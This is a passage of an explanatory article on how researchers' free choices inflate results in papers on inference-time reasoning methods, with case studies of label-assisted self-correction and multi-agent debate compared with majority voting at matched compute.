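# Researcher degrees of freedom in papers on inference-time reasoning methods

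## How reasoning methods are tested and where free choices enter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed afterwards, but the draws are random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

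Inference-time reasoning methods, also called test-time scaling, leave a model's weights unchanged and use more computation while it answers. A paper that proposes such a method usually supports it with a table comparing the method's score on a set of questions with that of a baseline, which is a simpler procedure or an earlier model. The difference between the scores can come from the researchers' choice of questions, settings, baseline or scoring rule, as well as from the method. Readers attribute it to the method, although they can't rule out the other causes from the table alone.

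### Three ways to spend more computation

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sort the methods by where the extra computation goes. One option is to lengthen a single line of reasoning. For instance, the program that runs the model can block the token that would end the answer, so that the model keeps working, or append a request to criticise the last step. This is simple to run, but a model that misread the problem at the start has to detect the mistake unaided, because there is no other attempt to fall back on.

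The program can instead use the computation to generate several complete answers and choose one. Under self-consistency, the model answers many times independently and the program submits the most frequent final answer. If 16 of 40 samples end in "12", 14 end in "15" and the rest are split among other answers, the program submits 12. Best-of-N samples N answers and submits the one ranked highest by a verifier, which is a program, a test suite or another model that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, it accepts more of them as N grows, so Best-of-N can become worse with more samples.

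The program can also search over partial answers. It keeps a few unfinished solutions, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, works roughly like this. If the program drops every partial solution that leads to the right answer, more computation later can't recover it. Many methods are hybrids, most often a search followed by a choice among the finished answers.

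In every family of methods, the score depends on more than the model. Hariri and colleagues write G(B) for the expected score when the procedure is allowed a budget B, averaged over questions and random draws. The definition doesn't require G to rise with B. G depends on the whole inference protocol, which is everything that turns a question into a submitted answer. A researcher has to choose each part of it: the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of samples, the selection rule, the stopping rule and the budget.

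### An imaginary paper

Suppose a team develops a method called Compare, in which a model answers a question eight times, reads the eight answers together, and then writes a final one. The team sets out in good faith to show that the method works.

Researchers test a reasoning method on questions from a benchmark, a published set with known answers. School arithmetic is unsuitable because a good model already gets nearly all of it right, so extra computation has almost nothing left to improve. Competition mathematics looks better, and researchers can use either the whole set or just the harder half. There is a good reason to leave out the easy problems, but doing so is also the first free choice.

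The team also has to choose a prompt for the comparison step. The first version does poorly, and they end up trying four wordings. They then choose the temperature T, which controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each candidate token i a score ℓ(i), and the program draws token i with probability proportional to exp(ℓ(i)/T). At a low T, the program nearly always draws the highest-scoring tokens, so the eight answers are almost alike and there is little to compare. At a high T, the answers contain more mistakes. The team tries 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. They also consider whether four or sixteen answers would work better than eight, and whether the model should read the full reasoning or only the final results. Each combination of these choices is a variant of the method.

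The baseline needs more thought than it usually gets. Compare uses nine calls to the model and a single answer uses one, so a win over a single answer may show only that nine calls beat one. Self-consistency over nine samples is a fairer baseline, but whether its budget matches depends on the unit. Both methods use nine calls, but Compare uses more tokens because its last call has to read eight answers. Token counts also depend on the accounting convention. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, found two conventions that differ by a factor of two on the same stored request.

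Then the harness, the software around the model during the test, has to find the final answer in a page of text. Researchers must decide whether "0.5" matches "1/2" and how to treat a reply that hits the length limit before it reaches a conclusion. These details can affect scores. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which the model LLaMA-65B, with identical weights, scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU under one group's evaluation code and 48.8 under another's. The two programs differed in their prompt templates and in how they extracted answers.

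The team must also pick a metric. They could report pass@1, the share of questions that one sampled answer gets right, or pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of several samples is correct. Pass@k makes a method look better than it is if the method has no way of finding the correct sample. The team must also decide how many seeds to run, where a seed is the number that fixes the random draws in one run. Finally, they write the table, which has one row for Compare. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score.

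Two question sets, four prompt wordings, three temperatures, six method variants and two baselines make 288 possible comparisons, before counting choices of harness, metric or seed. The team could defend nearly all of them to a reviewer. The problem is that the team can choose which one to report after seeing the results.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. Here it covers any choice in designing, running, analysing or reporting a study that researchers can make after seeing how it affects the result.

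The nominal false-positive rate in psychology is 5 per cent, meaning that if a treatment does nothing, one study in twenty should still find a "significant" effect. To test how flexible analysis changes that rate, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and counted how often at least one permissible analysis came out significant. Their simulated researcher could use either of two outcome measures or their average; add ten observations per group if the first twenty gave no significant result; include gender in the analysis in two ways or leave it out; and report any two of three experimental conditions, or the trend across all three. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7 and 12.6 per cent, and all four together raised it to 60.7 per cent.

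The combined figure is so high because the options within the four liberties multiply. If k independent tests each err 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^k, which is less than 19 per cent for k = 4. But if every option combines with every other, the four liberties allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses of the same data. These analyses overlap heavily, yet they raise the chance of a false positive about as much as 18 independent tests would. The options in the Compare paper multiply in the same way.

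Simmons and colleagues then demonstrated the problem with real participants. They reported that 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or to an instrumental piece. According to their dates of birth, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, adjusted for their fathers' ages, p = .040), which implied, absurdly, that the song had made people younger. Every statement in the report was true, but it omitted that there had been 34 students and a third song; that the researchers checked for significance after about every ten participants; that they had also asked about mothers' ages, the square root of 100, Canadian quarterbacks and many other things; and that the difference was far from significant without the adjustment for father's age (p = .33). Simmons and colleagues do not attribute such results to malice. When the right decision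 is unclear, honest people tend to find reasons for the option that gives the answer they hoped for.

Researcher degrees of freedom can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. If y is the data, φ is all the decisions that go into an analysis, and T is the resulting test, then researchers who preregister fix φ in advance and compute T(y; φ). Researchers who are fishing compute T for many values of φ and publish the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data, so that different data would have led them to a different test. Researchers can do this without being dishonest.

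In the Compare paper, for example, the team could run the method once, find a gain on long problems but not on short ones, and reason that comparing answers should help only when there is a lot to compare. The paper would then be about long problems. If the gain had appeared on short problems instead, the team could have argued equally well that eight long answers are too much for the model to read. Either way, the team could truthfully say that it ran one experiment and had a theory.

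Gelman and Loken also say that the many possible analyses do little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. If a method lifts a score from 20 to 80, a change of wording will not erase the gain. Smaller gains are less secure, yet papers make large claims for them. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, reports that the share of papers claiming "state-of-the-art" results in the abstract frequently exceeds 30 per cent at major AI venues. It also cites earlier work in which variation from data sampling, settings and test-set construction was often about as large as the reported improvements.

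### Nerfing and hacking

Machine learning researchers have slang for two ways of biasing a comparison. Nerfing a baseline means weakening it, usually by putting less effort into it than into the new method. Hacking a comparison means choosing the settings shared by both methods after seeing which ones favour the new method.

The team nerfs self-consistency if it tries four prompt wordings for Compare but gives self-consistency the first one that came to mind. It hacks if it tries four ways of presenting the questions to both methods and keeps the one with the widest gap. With runtime settings, the team can nerf self-consistency by running it at a temperature so low that its samples barely differ, or hack by trying several temperatures for both methods and reporting the one where Compare leads. It can also hack the subset, by cutting the benchmark down until Compare wins, or the harness, by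 picking whichever answer-extraction script gives the best result.

A careful reader can find evidence of nerfing, because the two methods in the table were treated differently. Hacking is harder to detect because both methods are treated equally in the published comparison, and the bias comes from leaving out other runs. Nerfing is also easier to do by accident, since people naturally spend longer on the prompt for their own method, whereas it is harder to cut a benchmark down repeatedly without noticing.

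### What differs from psychology

Testing another configuration of a language model takes seconds and costs cents, as Vaccaro (2026) observes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, while a psychologist who wants to rerun an experiment has to recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval. To show what such easy retries make possible, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

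Vaccaro, writing about behavioural experiments, argues that ordinary benchmark testing is also easy to repeat but leaves less room for choice because its questions are fixed and its metrics are standard. Fixed questions do limit choice, but researchers testing inference-time methods still choose the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples, which are a large part of what they are proposing. Standard metrics also leave room for choice. Masters and colleagues took stored outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the rule for turning them into a score. Scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points, and in some cases leading models swapped places.

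Benchmark questions and their answers are public, and researchers use them repeatedly, whereas a psychologist can test each hypothesis on new people. A team may therefore know quite well, before it chooses a test, which kinds of question its model tends to miss. A new benchmark does not necessarily solve this problem, because it may contain old data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent reused data from existing ones.

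Simmons and colleagues could take it for granted that psychologists ran significance tests, but only 16.0 per cent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers introduce benchmarks rather than methods, but such tests seem to be rare in methods papers too. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, note that researchers compare reasoning methods by a single number per task. They ran ten such methods 30 times each on one model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best method outscored its nearest rival in only 77 per cent of paired runs, so a team that ran each once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of missing the better one. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, did not eliminate the variation. The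 5 per cent error rate that psychologists claimed was far too low, but critics could at least check it, which they cannot do when a paper reports only two scores and no error rate.

### How often it happens

A list of what can go wrong, however long, doesn't show how often it does. The nearest counts come from other fields. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), a review of papers that use language models for software tasks, found that 46.5 per cent mention, fully or in part, that the authors refined their prompts. The other 53.5 per cent don't mention it, but some of those authors may have kept the first prompt they wrote, so this figure is not the share of papers that concealed refinement.

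*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on machine learning for the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93 per cent claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines. The review itself, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), also describes articles that give the running time for some equations and not others, or that use a strong baseline in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract. The 79 per cent figure cannot safely be applied to reasoning methods, which have different baselines and computing requirements. Nobody appears to have counted the corresponding share of reasoning papers, which would be those that show a method beating a single answer but never compare it with self-consistency at a matched budget.

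## Self-correction that was told when to stop

Researchers have worked out in detail how free choices inflated the results of particular reasoning papers. One of the clearest cases is self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then revises it. Several teams reported large gains from self-correction in 2023, but in some of their experiments the program that ran the model used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

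### The review loops of 2023

The simplest of these methods is RCI ("recursively criticizes and improves"), which Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. After the model gives a first answer, the program sends it a second prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then a third asking for an improved answer. The program can repeat these two steps any number of times.

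In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built a similar loop, but put worked examples in the prompts so that the model would give feedback with a specific flaw and a specific fix. The loop runs for at most four rounds. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, from writing dialogue to speeding up code.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator scores each attempt at a task. If the attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the prompt before the model starts the whole task again. For programming tasks, the evaluator runs tests that the model wrote itself. For HotpotQA, it compares the model's answer with the correct one.

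A self-correction loop needs a stopping rule. A user who doesn't know the answer can stop after a fixed number of rounds or let the model decide. Kim and colleagues had the benchmark's answers (labels), and on reasoning questions they stopped their loop, RCI, as soon as the model's answer matched the label, with a limit of two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised GPT-3.5's score from 77.95 to 85.43 per cent, above the 82.28 per cent it scored when simply asked to think step by step. Without the label, RCI scored 72.83 per cent, below both the initial score and the step-by-step score. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 64.56 per cent at first, 68.11 with the label and 46.06 without it.

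Kim and colleagues explain in the text that the label ended the loop and that accuracy fell without it, and they give the lower scores in an appendix. But the reasoning tables in the main text include only the runs with the label, and in one caption they credit RCI with increasing the models' reasoning capability on all eight benchmarks. They cite earlier papers as precedent for the stopping rule and may have thought it was standard, but they had both sets of results when they wrote the paper and chose to feature the higher scores.

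### Removing the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the RCI and Reflexion prompts with the label and then again without it, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 on 200 from each to save money. For HotpotQA they used the same 100 questions as Shinn and colleagues. These are the percentages of correct answers at first and after up to two rounds of revision:

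| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with label | Revised without label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises with the label and falls without it. Some of the falls are too small to mean much. GPT-4's two-point fall on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions, and GPT-3.5's one-point fall on HotpotQA to one. GPT-3.5's 34-point fall on CommonSenseQA is certainly too large to be noise, but the wording of the prompt may have contributed to it. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often plausible enough to switch to.

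Huang and colleagues also tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including a neutral one that says the answer could be correct or incorrect. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.5 to 3 points lower than on its first answers, depending on the prompt and benchmark. Llama-2 fell much further, from 64.0 to 36.5 on CommonSenseQA even with the neutral prompt. None of the prompts raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

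### A guesser with the same help

The label has such a large effect because it rules out one kind of error. Revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net change in accuracy, which in simplified notation is

Δ = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Here A is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. If the program stops as soon as an answer is right, the model can't spoil a right answer, so h is zero. The change in accuracy, Δ, then can't be negative, however bad the model is at reviewing. Any gain comes entirely from r, which chance alone can make large.

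CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2 per cent of the questions wrong. Suppose a random guesser retried those questions instead of the model, with the same two retries and without repeating an option. It knows the first answer is wrong, so it picks one of the other four and is right with probability 1/4. If that fails, it picks one of the remaining three and is right with probability 1/3. It therefore corrects 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2 of the errors, which raises the score by 12.1 points to 87.9.

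The model's own reviews raised its accuracy to 89.7 per cent, about 22 more correct answers out of 1,221 than random guessing that never repeats an earlier answer would give. Guessing among all five options each time would correct 36 per cent of the errors and reach 84.5 per cent. Either kind of guessing would produce most of the reported 13.9-point gain without any ability to find mistakes.

Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number. The natural comparison there is with a model that starts afresh whenever its answer is wrong, since it may solve a problem on the second or third attempt by luck. Shinn and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HotpotQA, where their baseline models retried failed questions without writing notes and solved none of them. With Reflexion, GPT-4 went from 68 to 80 per cent when given the relevant documents. The notes therefore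 seem to have helped the model recover from errors, but only after the evaluator had identified them. Shinn and colleagues describe this as correction "without access to the ground truth answer". The model never saw the answer, but it was told after every attempt whether its own was correct.

### A first prompt that left out the task

Madaan and colleagues did not use labels in their main results, but Huang and colleagues object to their prompts for CommonGen-Hard, one of the seven Self-Refine tasks. In this task, the model has to write a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score is the percentage it includes. Self-Refine raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. However, the first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include every concept, whereas the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. The model therefore got a full description of the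 task only when revising.

Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the concepts. A single call with this prompt scored 81.8, compared with 67.0 for a Self-Refine loop of seven calls. When they applied the self-correction prompts to these better drafts, the score fell to 75.1. Their use of a different version of GPT-3.5 does not explain the result, because with the original prompts this version scored only 53.0 at first and 61.1 after self-correction.

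The baseline of 44.0 was therefore weakened, quite possibly by accident. This finding doesn't necessarily apply to the other six tasks. Madaan and colleagues also asked human judges to compare a refined output with four unrefined ones, and the judges still preferred the refined output. Huang and colleagues add that any such loop should be compared with other uses of the same number of model calls, an objection they also make to debate between copies of a model.

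### Feedback that a user really has

Outside feedback is legitimate if the user will have it too. A programmer can run a test suite and show the model the error messages, and Huang and colleagues recommend doing so. In Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments, the model wrote the tests itself, so the loop used nothing that a user would lack. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1 to 91.0 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 60 to 68 per cent on 50 hard problems in Rust. Without the tests, the Rust score fell to 52 per cent because the model could no longer tell when to stop and made harmful edits. Self-written tests can also pass faulty programs, and on a second set of Python problems the full method lowered the score from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent.

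For programming, Shinn and colleagues point out that several rival methods rely on the benchmark's true tests and so can't claim a pass@1 score. Yet in an appendix they report their own HotpotQA results as pass@1, although they used the true answers to decide which questions the model could retry. The objection to using true answers doesn't apply to the main experiments of Kim and colleagues, where the model operated simulated web pages and the loop ran either a set number of times or until the computer could execute the instruction.

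Results that depend on the label can still be useful as an upper bound, because they show how well a loop would work if something could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues reported theirs this way. Their ordinary loop barely changed accuracy in mathematics. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 per cent and GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1. For 94 per cent of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. A separate row, marked "Oracle", gives 68.9 for GPT-3.5 and 93.8 for GPT-4 when the label decided which answers to refine, so readers can see how much the label added. An upper bound also needs a baseline, and for CommonSenseQA the right one would be the guesser's 87.9 rather than the model's first 75.8.

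### Models trained to reason

The models in these experiments are now old. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers, to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often seem to check their work as they reason, so the results from 2023 might no longer hold.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much checking achieves by having eight reasoning models solve problems from five mathematics benchmarks. They located every candidate answer in each response and treated everything after the first as reflection. Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer as it was, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. This method misses mistakes that a model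 catches before its first candidate answer, so the figures may well understate how useful checking is. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, asked 34 models to improve their answers to 1,000 problems over up to five turns. The problems came from law, the humanities and other fields as well as mathematics, and each had a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Without feedback, the models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items they had missed, most of the larger models scored above 90 per cent by the fifth turn. This feedback gives much more help than a label that only marks an answer as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did improve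 without feedback on competition mathematics, though it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5 per cent less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training data, since ordinary examples seldom show anyone correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models do so constantly. This explains only part of the problem, because models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the errors they had actually made, even when Tsui presented those errors as the user's.

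Stronger models also have more right answers to lose in revision. Suppose revision repairs 40 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 3 per cent of right ones. By Zhang's formula, a model that starts at 60 per cent gains 14.2 points, while one that starts at 95 per cent loses almost a point. In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points, whereas Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. However, about half of Phi's first attempts hit a token limit before they finished, so its result is weak evidence about revision after complete reasoning.

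Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K was with Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent. The starting score is suspiciously low, given that the older but larger Llama-2 scored 62.0 in tests by Huang and colleagues. Perhaps a better first prompt would have raised it, as it did on CommonGen-Hard.

The best evidence in favour of self-correction comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Without any labels, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. It turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of the problems, compared with up to 13.25 per cent on reasoning and knowledge questions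 that were harder to check, where the gains were also smaller and less consistent. Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected revision to help, and they compared it with a single first answer. This leaves open whether using the extra calls to generate independent answers and take a vote would have helped more.

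## Multi-agent debate against voting at equal cost

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers before they revise their own. Papers should compare debate with self-consistency using the same amount of compute, to show what the discussion itself adds.

### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of ChatGPT, called agents, first answer a question independently. The program then pastes the other two agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". It can repeat this step for any number of rounds, and the agents nearly always end up agreeing.

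On 100 GSM8K questions, a single answer scored 77 per cent, a majority vote of three answers 81 and debate 85. Each score has an error margin of about four points, so debate's lead over voting could easily be chance. Debate beat voting by much more on arithmetic expressions, scoring 81.8 per cent against 69.0.

The vote used only the three initial answers, while the debate also used the revisions. More votes can raise a score without any discussion. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60 per cent of the time. If its answers are independent, a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a vote of nine with probability 0.733. A debate that generates nine answers therefore has to beat a vote of nine to show that discussion helps.

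Du and colleagues didn't test voting on their factual tasks because they considered individual responses hard to compare. That is true of the biographies they asked for, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to compare. Debate scored 71.1 on MMLU and a single answer scored 63.9, but readers can't tell how much of that gap voting would have closed.

One possible advantage of debate is that the agents can reach an answer none of them gave at first, whereas a vote can only choose among the answers already given. Du and colleagues show cases in which all the agents start with wrong answers and finish with the right one. Experiments would have to establish whether this happens often enough to justify the compute that debate uses.

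### Nine answers against nine

Huang and colleagues reran the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts, but on all 1,319 test questions instead of 100. A single answer scored 76.7 per cent. With more answers, the scores were:

| Answers generated | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate slightly outperforms voting over three answers but loses to voting over nine by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions, which is far more than chance would explain. The illustrations by Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1", so their two rounds may have meant six answers rather than nine, but debate also loses to voting over six. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a way of reaching consistency across several answers, with the model counting the votes.

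Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) object, in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, that this was one debate set-up on one benchmark of school arithmetic. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They tested 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four tasks and on biographies of 40 computer scientists. In the main debates, three agents answered over three rounds, the first of them independent, which makes nine answers. The control was nine independent answers from the same model, with a majority vote where the task allowed one. These are the mean scores in per cent:

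| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean of these four | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Biographies (correct share of checkable claims) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets where the models had room to improve. A paper that left out the voting results could truthfully report these gains as highly statistically significant. But voting did just as well on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points better on CommonSenseQA, while debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. The nine-point gap on biographies is less convincing, because the scoring pooled claims from nine drafts in the control and only three in the debate.

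The discussion did help. Agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6 per cent of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, mean accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent when the agents first read each other's answers, then stayed flat through five rounds. But voting on the same number of independent answers was at least as accurate.

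### Errors on either side

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, debate at first trailed voting by 1.84 points across the comparisons with matched temperatures. A debate transcript grows with every round, and some models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn. For five models, the transcript nearly filled the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, and left no room for an answer. The scoring program counted the resulting empty answers as wrong. In some of one model's seven-agent debates, 93 to 100 per cent of the final answers were empty. When the team reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

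Another error favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, debate beat voting by 3.2 points. The software was supposed to give reasoning models 40,960 tokens to think, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which got only 4,096. Their independent answers were often cut off before reaching a conclusion. Debaters were less affected because they could build on other agents' answers and finish sooner. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3 per cent and voting 54.9.

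Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found a similar problem in *The Cost of Consensus*. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer, Ministral-3-8B scored 26.3 points lower in debate than when its copies revised alone. By the last round, 82.2 per cent of the debaters' answers were unreadable because the agents ran out of tokens before stating a choice. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3.3 points.

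Researchers also have to decide when to stop looking for such errors, and they may well look harder when a result disappoints them. Ferreira and colleagues corrected both the overflowing transcripts and the token limits on GPQA, but a team that wanted debate to outperform voting could have fixed the transcripts and never checked the token limits.

### Does it matter what the other agents write?

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two conditions that replaced the discussion. In all three, ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, and in the noise condition, it received reasoning about unrelated problems. A single-answer control had no revision or vote.

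Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 questions from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers. A single answer scored 25.6 per cent and debate 58.8, but self-correction scored 61.0 and noise 63.2. The noise is an imperfect control because it may have shown the agents useful arithmetic steps, but reading about the actual problem still gave them no advantage. Self-correction also scored higher than debate in the other five combinations of model and benchmark, although the two differences for Llama-3.1-8B were not statistically significant.

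Reading other agents' answers may reduce accuracy because it makes the agents' errors less independent. On difficult MMLU subjects, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Agreement within the team reached 90.1 per cent, but accuracy was 60.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for self-correction.

The experiment lacks a plain vote at equal cost. This matters because revision did much better here than in most of the self-correction experiments described earlier. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7 per cent of the GSM-Hard questions, so a vote among them could not have scored higher. However, the first prompt told the model to use at most four lines, and the revision prompt did not. A single copy told to work carefully, with ten times the token allowance, scored 43.5 per cent. A vote among thirty independent answers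 with the better prompt would have matched the number of answers in the debate and shown whether revision was needed.

### The case for debate

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a debate between different models should help more. Du and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard 11, and the two together 17. *WISE* (2025) reports that a debate among different models produced substantially larger gains on the SMART-840 benchmark than self-consistency with eight samples per model, at a similar budget.

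A mixed team can also vote without debating, and Ferreira and colleagues tested this for 80 teams of three models. Debate scored 88.4 per cent, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models scored 89.4. The gap was almost the same on a second sample of questions. Debate scored higher in a few cases, including by 2.8 points on MMLU for four-model teams that included their weakest model twice. Mixing models often helped a great deal, but voting alone gave most of the benefit.

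Personas are an easier way to make agents differ. When Du and colleagues told the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, their MMLU score rose from 71.1 to 74.2. Ferreira and colleagues used stranger personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and the mean over their four tasks fell from 84.4 to 81.9. Both results could hold, because sensible personas might help where bizarre ones hurt, but a gain of three questions in a hundred is weak evidence that personas help.

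Debate has a clearer advantage when the agents know something that the judge does not. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues in which debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The judge did better after hearing the debate than when answering directly. Taking more votes from the judge would not supply the missing facts. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. Debate is also used differently here, to help a judge assess answers rather than to help copies of a model produce them.

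Wunderlich and colleagues provide the best evidence for debate as a way of producing answers. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and varied the number of agents and rounds. A single answer scored 64.3 per cent. The best self-consistency run, with ten answers, scored 68.7 per cent, and the best debate, with four agents over two rounds, scored 70.0. Mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of agents reads and combines the answers from the layer before, reached 71.4. Wunderlich and colleagues describe the budgets as comparable.

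Debate leads voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents leads it by 2.7, but each score has a confidence interval of about three points either way. Each score is also the best of several configurations tested on the same questions, and debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary while voting has one. The best mixture-of-agents run generated 16 answers, compared with ten for the best vote, though more votes might not have closed the gap, because voting scores had levelled off at about ten answers. Debate's lead is harder to attribute to extra answers, since its best run used only eight, but it is also the smaller lead.

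### What counts as equal cost

Wunderlich and colleagues measured cost as estimated computing time, which is kinder to debate than a count of all tokens. A debater has to read the other agents' answers, and reading is faster than writing. To write each token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, whereas it can read a whole prompt after fetching them once. Their formulas imply that writing a token takes

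p × F / (2 × B × M)

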